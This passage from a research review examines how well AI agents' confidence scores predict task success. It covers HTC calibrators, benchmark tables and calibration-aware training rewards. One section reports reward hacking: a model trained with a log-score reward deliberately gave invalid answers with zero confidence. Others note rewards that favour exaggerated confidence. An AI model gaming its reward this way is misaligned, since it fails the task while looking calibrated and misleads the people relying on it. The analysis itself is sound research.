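For example, suppose a set of runs all end with a confidence of 0.9. Half of them had a sudden drop in confidence along the way, and 50% of these succeeded. The other half were steady, and 90% of these succeeded. A calibrator that uses only the final confidence can do no better than score every run 0.7, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. A calibrator that also uses the drop can score the two groups 0.5 and 0.9, which lowers the Brier score to 0.17.

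This compares the best possible rules, which nobody can find from 400 runs. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a calibrator with restricted weights can do on new runs than on the runs used to fit it. The limit shrinks as the number of runs grows and rises only slowly with the number of features. But for 400 runs and 95% certainty, one of its two terms alone is 0.20 on the Brier scale, where always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The proof gives a reason to prefer few features and small weights, but it can't guarantee that a calibrator fitted on 400 runs is any good.

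Zhang and colleagues also explain why last-step confidence tends to be too high. Suppose a run has three subgoals with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, and it needs all three. If the subgoals are independent, the run succeeds 51% of the time, but an agent that considers only the last subgoal is 95% confident. The conclusion doesn't depend on the independence they assume, because the chance of reaching all the subgoals can never exceed the chance of reaching the last one. It does depend on the last step's confidence ignoring the earlier steps, which it may not always do. An agent that realizes at the end that it opened the wrong report could lower its confidence, or go back and open the right one.

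### Results on eight benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on three sets of factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four sets of harder reasoning problems (MATH500, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) and the open-ended tasks of GAIA. They used 448 runs for GPQA, 165 for GAIA and 500 for each of the other benchmarks. The agents wrote Python code to call tools such as web search. HTC improved on the original confidence scores for all six models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, but they compared the models only on SimpleQA. It also improved on the original scores in both agent frameworks, which they compared only on GPQA.

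Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each answer as correct or incorrect. On a sample, its grades matched those of human experts 90 to 95% of the time. That is accurate enough for most of the benchmarks, but it could be a problem on HLE, where the agent rarely succeeds. If 5% of the grades for the 500 HLE runs were wrong, there would be 25 wrong labels in a set that probably contains only about 50 successes.

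The table gives the ECE, Brier score and AUROC, in that order, for three of the benchmarks.

| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.12 / 0.20 / 0.66 | 0.45 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.53 / 0.61 |
| Last-step token probability | 0.10 / 0.19 / 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Last step with temperature scaling | 0.07 / 0.18 / 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.28 / 0.63 |
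| HTC-Full | 0.07 / 0.15 / 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.22 / 0.70 | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.62 |
| HTC-Reduced | 0.07 / 0.14 / 0.75 | 0.10 / 0.21 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.09 / 0.64 |

HTC-Reduced has the best Brier score and AUROC on all three benchmarks. Ranking improves most clearly on GPQA, where the AUROC rises from 0.61 to 0.71. Calibration improves most on HLE, but ranking hardly improves there. HTC-Full even ranks HLE runs slightly worse than the temperature-scaled last step does, despite using 47 more features, because its rule was fitted on a few hundred runs and falls short of the best possible one.

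### How much of the gain comes from knowing the success rate

To find out what HTC adds beyond the agent's success rate on a benchmark, one has to compare it with a constant score equal to that rate. The published tables leave out the success rates, but it is possible to estimate them. When a score hardly varies between runs, its resolution is close to zero, and Murphy's split of the Brier score becomes approximately

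Brier score ≈ *s*(1 − *s*) + ECE²

where *s* is the success rate. For the last-step token probability on HLE, subtracting 0.686² from 0.561 leaves 0.090 for *s*(1 − *s*), so *s* is about 10%. (The equation also allows 90%, but an agent can't be overconfident by 69 percentage points if it succeeds 90% of the time.)

On HLE, the hardest benchmark, giving every answer a score of 0.10 would therefore get a Brier score of about 0.090. HTC-Reduced gets 0.0897, so its excellent result is no better than that of a constant score, even though HTC has a modest ability to rank these runs.

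Zhang and colleagues applied a calibrator fitted on HLE to each of the other benchmarks, and it appears to have given nearly every run a similar low score. In the next table, the success rates and the constant's Brier scores are estimates from the same equation, and the last two columns are published results.

| Benchmark | Success rate | Brier score of a constant | Brier score of HTC-Reduced | AUROC of HTC-Reduced |
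|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| StrategyQA | 84% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| SimpleQA | 80% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | 72% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 40% | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| GAIA | 40% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| HLE | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

HTC improves on the constant by about a fifth on MATH500, by roughly a tenth on SimpleQA, HotpotQA and GPQA, and by little or nothing on StrategyQA, GAIA and HLE. These gains are much smaller than the gains over the agent's original scores.

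Temperature scaling was also an unfair baseline on the harder benchmarks because it cannot move a score across 0.5. If all the agent's scores on HLE stay at 0.5 or higher while it succeeds 10% of the time, the ECE cannot fall below 0.40. The actual ECE was 0.44, so temperature scaling did nearly as well as it could. On GPQA, the lowest possible ECE would be about 0.10, and temperature scaling reached 0.14. Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison.

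The base rate also affects how impressive a single corrected score is. One HLE question asks for the frequency of the last note of the German folk song "Hänschen klein" if the singer tunes each note exactly to the one before it. The agent got it wrong with a last-step confidence of 0.973, and HTC lowered this to 0.052. Knowing only that the agent gets about nine in ten HLE questions wrong would justify lowering the score to about 0.10, so only the further drop to 0.052 reflects anything about this run.

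A SimpleQA example is more convincing. The agent was asked how many corners Barcelona took in a 2006 football match, and it answered zero when the correct number was three. Its last-step confidence was 0.747, but HTC's score was 0.121. The agent succeeds on about 80% of SimpleQA questions, so HTC's low score must come from something in the run itself, not the base rate. However, Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often HTC does this well.

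### Which features carry the signal

Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and refitted the calibrator with every combination of the four feature families to find out which features matter. With all 48 features, the calibrator had an AUROC of 0.843 and a Brier score of 0.147. Stability was the best single family, with an AUROC of 0.828, followed by position (0.823), dynamics (0.794) and structure (0.783). They call dynamics the strongest family in the paper's text, but their table shows stability. Any three families together reached an AUROC of about 0.84, almost the same as all four.

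The AUROC of 0.843 is higher than HTC-Reduced got on any single benchmark, probably because the benchmarks were pooled. Most of the successes in the pool come from easy benchmarks and many of the failures come from HLE, so a calibrator can rank runs well just by recognizing which benchmark they belong to. If every run were given its benchmark's estimated success rate from above, the AUROC would be about 0.81 and the Brier score about 0.148. The 48 features add little to that baseline. Recognizing difficult tasks is useful if the analyst can't tell which questions are hard, but it doesn't show whether the agent opened the wrong report.

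Zhang and colleagues also present the weights as a way to diagnose why agents fail. Features of the first and last steps most often had the largest weight. They mattered most on GPQA, while a wider mix of features mattered on SimpleQA. I would be careful with this reading for two reasons.

The definitions contain four pairs of identical features under different names, and the fit can divide the weight within each pair arbitrarily. The feature called entropy also depends heavily on the length of the step. It measures how evenly confidence is spread over the step's tokens, so a step of 100 equally confident tokens has an entropy of 4.6 and one of 200 has 5.3. A large weight on entropy could therefore mean that hesitant steps tend to fail, or only that long steps do.

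### A re-test on coding agents

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. It tests HTC against the agent's overall token probability, calibrated on the same runs as HTC. The agents used three small open models and had up to ten turns to write shell commands, database queries or Python functions. Automatic checks decided whether they had succeeded, which avoids the errors of an AI judge.

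HTC ranked runs better than this rival in all nine combinations of model and task, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.80 against 0.45 to 0.70. Its Brier score was better in eight of the nine. Based on the success rates that Mammen and colleagues report, its Brier score also beat that of a constant base rate in eight, by a quarter at most. But its ECE was better than the rival's in only four. As in the original results, the extra features mainly improve discrimination once both scores have been fitted to the same runs, and a much simpler method can provide calibration.

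Mammen and colleagues also built a calibrator from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. They averaged the activations at the end of each action, compressed them to 64 numbers and fitted a logistic regression. This calibrator had a higher AUROC than HTC in eight of the nine combinations, for example 0.84 against 0.74 for the largest model on database queries. The result supports the idea of adding a calibrator, since the agent itself stays the same, but it also means that the activations contain information about success that token probabilities lack. Reading activations requires running the model oneself, so this method can't be used with the analyst's commercial agent.

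### What HTC needs from the agent

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that HTC cannot work with models that withhold token probabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude. Even a provider that releases them may omit them for parts of a run. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) found in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* that agents calling tools through a provider's built-in interface did not give comparable token probabilities for those calls. The researchers had to make their agents write each action as ordinary text, which most deployed agents don't do.

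HTC's other limit, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that it needs a finished run. Half of the position features describe the last step, and several others compare the beginning with the end. HTC can still help the analyst decide whether to check a figure, but it can't be used to stop a failing run early. Zhang and colleagues suggest fitting versions on partial runs, but they have not tested one. They also prove that, for the best possible rule, later steps can only improve the prediction.

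HTC also doesn't use tool results directly. If the agent's code crashes, the score changes only through the model's confidence in the tokens it writes afterwards. In *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026) treat tool results as direct evidence. Their method starts with the odds of success and, for each piece of evidence, multiplies them by how often that evidence occurs in successful runs divided by how often it occurs in failed ones.

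Suppose the analyst's agent succeeds half the time, and its code crashes in 20% of successful runs and 60% of failed ones. A crash multiplies the odds of success by 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, so the chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. A run without a crash multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, so the chance rises to 67%. The model's uncertainty about its own text also multiplies the odds, by a separate ratio.

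Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the run succeeded. Evidence from successive steps rarely is, since an agent that is unsure at one step is often unsure at the next for the same reason. In an idealized model, Vazhentsev and colleagues show that treating *K* steps with correlation *ρ* as independent exaggerates the logarithm of the combined ratio by a factor of 1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*. For ten steps with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, which is enough to turn a mild suspicion into near certainty.

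They tested their methods with five models in 15 environments and mainly measured ranking. The basic version had the highest average ranking scores on coding and retrieval, while a version that treats the run's length, earlier steps and last step separately did best on interactive tasks. One variant uses only tool results, not token probabilities, so this kind of calibrator could be used with a model like Claude. It still needs labelled runs to estimate the ratios.

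### Scores that need no labelled runs

An analyst who has no labelled runs could try one of the confidence scores developed for single answers. Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether these scores work on agents. They used five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, and four sets of tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools, for a total of 20 combinations. One set was BFCL-v4, which has 200 tool-calling tasks. The others were the retail (114 tasks), airline (50) and telecom (114) parts of τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents.

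The table shows what each type of score costs and the AUROC of its best variant, averaged over the combinations.

| Type of score | Extra cost per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment of the finished run | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between runs on the actions taken | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between runs on the final message | Three runs | 0.60 |
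| Agreement between runs on the outcome | Three runs and three calls to a second model | 0.69 |

These averages look somewhat better than they should because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best variant for each combination after seeing the results. This helps the types with several variants, but not agreement on the outcome, which has only one.

Token probabilities did badly despite that advantage. Their usefulness depended on the rule for combining the turns of a run, and no rule worked everywhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the average over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73, but the first turn alone had 0.23, so runs with a more confident start were more likely to fail. Of 240 results for different variants, models and tasks, 91 were below 0.5. Many of these could be due to chance, but in 21 the whole 95% interval was below 0.5. This is a good argument for a fitted calibrator like HTC, which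 can learn from labelled runs which turns matter and in which direction.

Self-assessment means giving the model the transcript of its finished run and asking whether it succeeded. In one version, the model states a probability, which doesn't require access to token probabilities. In the other, it answers TRUE or FALSE, and the score is the probability of the token TRUE. The second version had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4 but 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. The agent's success rate didn't explain the difference. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of the airline tasks, yet their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66.

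To compute the agreement scores, Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times and compared these runs with the original. The simplest variant that worked well measures how similar the sets of tools used in the runs were. Another has a second model, a small version of Gemini, judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. This variant had the best single result on the airline tasks, an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, but its AUROC fell to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecom tasks.

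GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the second model was mostly comparing failures with failures. Across τ²-bench, two successful runs matched 95% of the time, a success and a failure 22% of the time, and two failures 40% of the time. A match is therefore a good sign when the agent usually succeeds, but a less reliable one when it usually fails, because it can fail in the same way each time.

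Bouchard and Chauhan also ranked runs by length alone, with shorter runs higher. This takes much less computation than measuring agreement on the outcome and did almost as well, with the number of turns averaging an AUROC of 0.66 over the 15 combinations from τ²-bench, compared with 0.68 for agreement. On the airline tasks, the number of tool calls ranked runs better than either kind of self-assessment for all five models. Lin and colleagues' step counter did similarly well against stated confidence in ALFWorld. The exact order of the methods is uncertain because the airline results come from only 50 tasks per model, but any calibrator for agents should have to beat a count of steps.

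None of these scores is calibrated as it stands. The ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 for the stated self-assessments and from 0.07 to 0.43 for agreement on the outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that an agreement rate was never meant to be a probability of success. An analyst can use one to decide which figures to check first, but still needs labelled runs to calibrate it.

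## The view that the agent must be taught to judge its own chances

HTC leaves the agent unchanged and uses an external predictor to estimate confidence from the record of its run. The rival view is that the agent itself should supply the confidence score, with the help of better questions or training. Xuan and colleagues object that an external predictor does not improve the confidence the agent states.

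One argument for this view is that the agent may have information about its run that an observer can't see. The other is that many uses require a score while the agent is still working. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, for example, the agent acts normally as long as its stated confidence stays above a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, and stops to reflect when its confidence falls below that. HTC's score comes after the last step, which is too late to prompt reflection during the run.

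### Asking before, during and after the task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how far asking better questions can improve estimates of an agent's success. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model, called the assessor, estimated the chance of success. Before the task, the assessor could read the code but not run it. During the task, it saw the run so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In one variation, they instructed it to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

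The table shows the average estimate, the ECE and the AUROC.

| Model | Success rate | Before the task | After the task | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 0.35 / 0.62 | 73% / 0.42 / 0.58 | 61% / 0.30 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 0.77 / 0.53 | 77% / 0.66 / 0.51 | 62% / 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 0.38 / 0.64 | 61% / 0.37 / 0.55 | 47% / 0.24 / 0.64 |

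Every average is far too high. Gemini's assessor predicted 77% success after the task, when the agent had succeeded 22% of the time.

All three assessors ranked the tasks slightly better before the attempt than after seeing the patch, even though they had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch is reassuring, whether or not it works. On one task, an assessor gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on a setting name that it couldn't look up. It gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, which then failed. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences in AUROC is statistically significant, but all three models show the same pattern, which is suggestive.

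Telling the assessor to look for bugs gave the best ECE for every model. For Claude, it lowered the estimates by 16 points on failed patches and by 8 on successful ones, so it may also have helped to tell them apart. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search, which also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. A constant score equal to the success rate would have had a better Brier score than the bug search for every model: 0.23 instead of 0.31 for GPT, 0.17 instead of 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 instead of 0.26 for Claude.

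The estimates made during the task fell as the run went on. Claude's fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, with about the same drop on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. After seeing the patch, Claude's assessor estimated 61%. These large swings on the same 100 tasks suggest the estimate depends heavily on what the assessor sees and how the question is worded.

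These assessors had no memory of doing the work, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether an agent knows how its own run went. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) had the working agent estimate its chance of success after every tool call on 500 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models tested became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking tasks by chance of success at the end than after the first step.

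The results are better for web research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for their confidence at every step while they searched for answers to hard questions. Confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, well above that of any measure based on token probabilities. Li and colleagues also fitted models that combined stated confidence with four such measures, but none ranked runs better than stated confidence alone. This is good evidence for asking the agent for its confidence, although HTC uses many more features than Li and colleagues did.

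Halfway through the run, however, the AUROC was only 0.60. Li and colleagues think this is because agents often abandon one line of search for another, which happened at least once in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. Confidence in an abandoned line is a poor guide to whether the final answer is right. In command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes and agents switch less often, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

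Even at the last step, the web research agents were badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 65% on runs that succeeded 31% of the time. Newer models are also overconfident before they start a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on two sets of terminal tasks by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

Asking an agent about its uncertainty can also make it slightly worse at its task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking across five models and five benchmarks. The average success rate was 28.6% with the simplest and 27.0% with the one that required the most detail.

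A simple way to teach a model is to show it its own past results. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could solve about half. Each model saw how its earlier contracts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. No model learned to estimate its chances correctly, since all of them still predicted success more than half the time after nine contracts. Sonnet 3.5 mostly became more cautious, without getting better at recognizing which contracts it could complete.

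### What only the agent could know

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's internal activations hold information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used the model's own activations as it read the question, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well.

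One reason is that models tend to find the same questions hard. The models in this test were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the remaining questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions for facts, by about 5%, but not for mathematics. This makes sense if a model can detect whether it remembers a fact, while any capable reader can see how hard a mathematics problem is.

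*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found even less evidence that a model has inside knowledge of its own correctness. After training on the task, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. The paper calls the overall evidence mixed.

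These experiments used single answers, whereas an agent also leaves a long record of its work. Anyone who reads that record can see that the analyst's agent opened the report for the wrong year. Some useful information may still exist only inside the model. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that an agent's internal states revealed silent failures better than the length or wording of its transcript, and Mammen and colleagues got better rankings from activations than from HTC. In both cases an external classifier extracted the information, so the results are a reason to want access to the activations, but they don't show that the agent must state its own confidence.

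### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Xuan and colleagues' main argument for training is their finding that search makes a small model more confident in wrong answers, while running code makes it less confident in them. They suspect that the model treats having searched as a sign that its answer is right, because a search engine nearly always returns something.

The search tool accounts for only part of the rise. On HotpotQA, average confidence in wrong answers was 0.86 without tools, 0.91 when the model could search, and 0.97 after training that rewarded correct answers regardless of the stated confidence. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, search accounted for 0.02 of the total rise of 0.07. On both datasets, at least half of the rise therefore came with the training.

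Xuan and colleagues changed that reward. In their form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. They began with a reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual point for a correct answer:

*R* = *y* − *λ*(*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* is the stated confidence, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. With *λ* = 1, a correct answer given with confidence 0 earns no more than a wrong answer given with confidence 0.

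This weakens the incentive to get hard questions right. An honest agent whose chance of being correct is *p* can expect a reward of *p* − *λp*(1 − *p*). With *λ* = 1, this is *p*², so raising its chance from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 if the reward counts accuracy alone. With *λ* = 1/3, the increase is about 0.08.

A log score is worse than the Brier penalty because it can reward deliberate failure. An honest agent with a 10% chance of being right would expect a score of 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* showed this on a toy task. The model trained with the log score gave invalid answers with zero confidence nearly every time, so it had a perfect ECE of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%. The model trained with the Brier penalty had 34% accuracy and an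 ECE of 0.02.

Xuan and colleagues propose the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR) to keep the reward for correct answers clearly above the reward for wrong ones. A correct answer earns 1 + *β*₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²), which is at least 1, and a wrong one earns −*β*₂*q*², which is at most 0. The table shows accuracy, ECE and AUROC on Natural Questions.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
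|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% / 0.53 / 0.60 | 45.7% / 0.45 / 0.63 | 61.1% / 0.36 / 0.56 |
| Brier penalty, *λ* = 1 | 22.3% / 0.09 / 0.94 | 28.5% / 0.12 / 0.92 | 65.2% / 0.22 / 0.69 |
| Brier penalty, *λ* = 1/3 | 44.5% / 0.31 / 0.68 | 44.2% / 0.27 / 0.72 | 67.7% / 0.28 / 0.63 |
| MSCR | 45.5% / 0.30 / 0.70 | 45.5% / 0.27 / 0.72 | 69.3% / 0.24 / 0.64 |

The full Brier penalty gave the best calibration and ranking, but the two smaller models lost much of their accuracy. MSCR kept the accuracy and improved both calibration and ranking. It also cut the ECE of agents that solve mathematics problems with code, from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH500 and from 0.69 to 0.57 on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems.

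MSCR is more similar to the Brier penalty than it looks. If *β*₁ and *β*₂ have the same value *β*, dividing the reward by 1 + *β* gives the formula above, with *λ* = *β*/(1 + *β*). If they differ, the agent no longer gets the best reward by stating its true chance. The main lesson is probably that the calibration penalty has to be small compared with the reward for being right.

The agents trained with MSCR are still poorly calibrated. Their Brier scores on Natural Questions were 0.30, 0.27 and 0.26. Giving every answer a confidence score equal to the agent's accuracy would have done better, at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.21. The comparison with temperature scaling favors training, because Xuan and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it. Training more clearly improved how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, which temperature scaling can't improve. All the models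 were small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

### Rewarding every step against the final outcome

Xuan and colleagues train the confidence that comes with the final answer. Hathidara trains an agent to state, at every step, the chance that the whole run will succeed. The agent writes its next action and then a number from 0 to 100. Once the run has ended, its outcome *Y* (1 or 0) serves as the label for every step, and the confidence *c* at each step earns

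*r* = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

If the agent's true chance of success at a step is *p*, the expected value of the penalty (*c* − *Y*)² works out as it did for the Brier score of a single run:

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *c*² − 2*pc* + *p* = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the term (*c* − *p*)² depends on the stated confidence, so the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*. If the analyst's agent has a 30% chance of success, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 0.9 gives 0.43. The reward scores each step separately, as the Trajectory Proper Score does, so exaggerating at one step can't make up for another.

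The agent must also keep trying to succeed. In the online version of the training, it makes six attempts at each task. Each step gets credit for how far its attempt's outcome was above or below the average of the six, plus how far its own confidence reward was above or below average. If two of the six attempts succeed, the outcome part is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 for steps in the successful attempts and −0.33 for steps in the others.

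The proof covers only the Brier reward, but the reward for all four online agents included another term. For two of them, this was a small bonus for moderate confidence, 0.1 × 4*c*(1 − *c*), meant to keep the scores from collapsing to 0 or 1. Adding it to the plain Brier reward moves the best score to report from the true chance of success, *p*, to (*p* + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with a 5% chance earns the most on average by reporting 18%. The other two got a bonus for scores far from the average for the task, which rewards exaggeration.

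### What the training achieved

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B offline, on recorded runs of the untrained model in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld (a set of text adventure games). The table gives the AUROC on other recorded runs, counting each step separately. The last column shows a simple baseline that predicts success from the step number and the length of the agent's output, without using the agent's confidence.

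| Environment | Stated confidence, untrained | Stated confidence, trained | Step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Training made a nearly useless confidence score informative. The tenth of steps with the highest confidence came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But the baseline did better in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Like Lin and colleagues' step counter, it benefits because failed runs tend to be long. When Hathidara removed everything that step number and output length could explain, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the untrained confidence, so training added information that those two measures lack.

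The form of the reward made little difference to how well the confidence scores ranked successes above failures. On WebShop, six calibration rewards gave AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.88, with overlapping error margins. One of them used the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which encourages exaggerated scores. Exaggeration doesn't affect AUROC if the order of the scores stays the same, so this result doesn't show that the six rewards produce equally well-calibrated scores.

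In the online experiments, the agent learned from its own new attempts in ALFWorld. On 128 new tasks, the ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. The success rate stayed at about 20%. A control agent that Hathidara trained only to write its confidence in the right format had an ECE of 0.43, so the improvement came from the calibration reward.

Much of this improvement comes from learning the base rate. Because failed runs are longer, only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average confidence was 0.48 before training and 0.08 to 0.16 afterwards. The trained agents had Brier scores of 0.04 to 0.05, the same as they would get by always reporting the base rate. The two agents with the bonus for moderate confidence had the highest average confidence, 0.16, and the highest ECEs, 0.11 to 0.12. This is expected, because their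 reward favors scores above the true chance of success when success is unlikely.

The first three steps give a better test, since about 20% of them belong to successful runs. On these steps, training raised the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, 49% led to success before training and 56 to 66% did afterwards.

### Separating difficulty, position and foresight

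An agent's confidence at a given step can rank successes above failures because it reflects how easy the task is, how close the run is to its end, or whether this attempt is going better than others at the same task. Only the third requires predicting how this particular attempt will turn out.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how task difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. An agent tried two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Giving every attempt at the first task a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.1 produces an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 among attempts at the same task.

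Hathidara separates these effects by restricting which steps the AUROC compares. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and also matching the step number removes the effect of position. To measure the effect of difficulty alone, Hathidara gives every step the average confidence for its task. The table shows the online ALFWorld results.

| What the AUROC compares | Steps | Untrained | Four trained agents |
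|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful and failed runs | First three | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Any successful and failed runs | First only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Average confidence for each task | First three | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | First three | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Attempts at the same task, same step number | All | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Training made the agents better at recognizing difficult tasks. The trained agents ranked tasks better than chance at the first step, when they had chosen an action but hadn't seen its result. In a smaller test, the untrained agent gave a confidence score of exactly 0.50 at the first step of every task when it always chose its most likely output. Within a task, no change was clearly different from zero, and no trained agent met the target for foresight that Hathidara had set in advance. Only 15 to 20 tasks per agent had both successful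 and failed attempts, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

The training method helps explain this pattern. When all six attempts at a task fail, the calibration reward pushes the agent's confidence down at every step, including the first. The agent learns that attempts at this kind of task fail, but because the outcomes are all the same, it gets no information about what separates a good attempt from a bad one.

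In TextWorld, within-task ranking in the first three steps improved by 0.07 on the tasks that could be compared directly. But the overall within-task AUROC for those steps was still close to guessing after training, at 0.51. The success rate in TextWorld rose from 15% to 26%.

Knowing which questions the agent tends to get wrong helps the analyst decide which figures to check. It helps much less in deciding whether to stop the current run and start again, because the question will be just as hard on the next run.

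### Training compared with an added calibrator

Training requires access to the model's weights, so the analyst can't do it with a commercial agent. HTC requires token probabilities, which many providers withhold. But once a developer has trained the model, its confidence appears as ordinary text that any user can read, so a company that hides token probabilities could still offer calibrated stated confidence.

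HTC needs far less data and computing than online training. It uses a few hundred labelled runs and takes less than a second to fit, whereas one of Hathidara's online training runs on ALFWorld used 2,880 attempts at tasks and took about eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The whole project took about 200 processor-hours. Offline training is much closer to HTC, using 200 to 372 recorded games per environment and about ten minutes of computing for a typical comparison run. But Hathidara tested the offline agents only on recordings of the untrained model, so those results don't show how accurate the agents' scores would be on their own new runs.

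The best argument for training is that the trained agent gives a score from the first step. But an external predictor can also estimate difficulty early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure on 134 tasks with an AUROC of 0.83 before the agent had done anything, using only each task's subject area and the difficulty grade from the benchmark's creators. Predictors that used the start of the run were not much better than Hathidara's agents at predicting outcomes within a task. For three Llama models on coding tasks, the within-task AUROC was 0.54 after five turns. For a larger Qwen model, it stayed at about 0.50 for the first twenty turns.

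The two approaches can also interfere with each other. Hathidara compared stated confidence with token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means the model strongly favors one token. The table shows the AUROC for predicting success from low entropy, before and after offline training.

| Environment | Before training | After training |
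|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TextWorld | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| WebShop | 0.81 | 0.43 |

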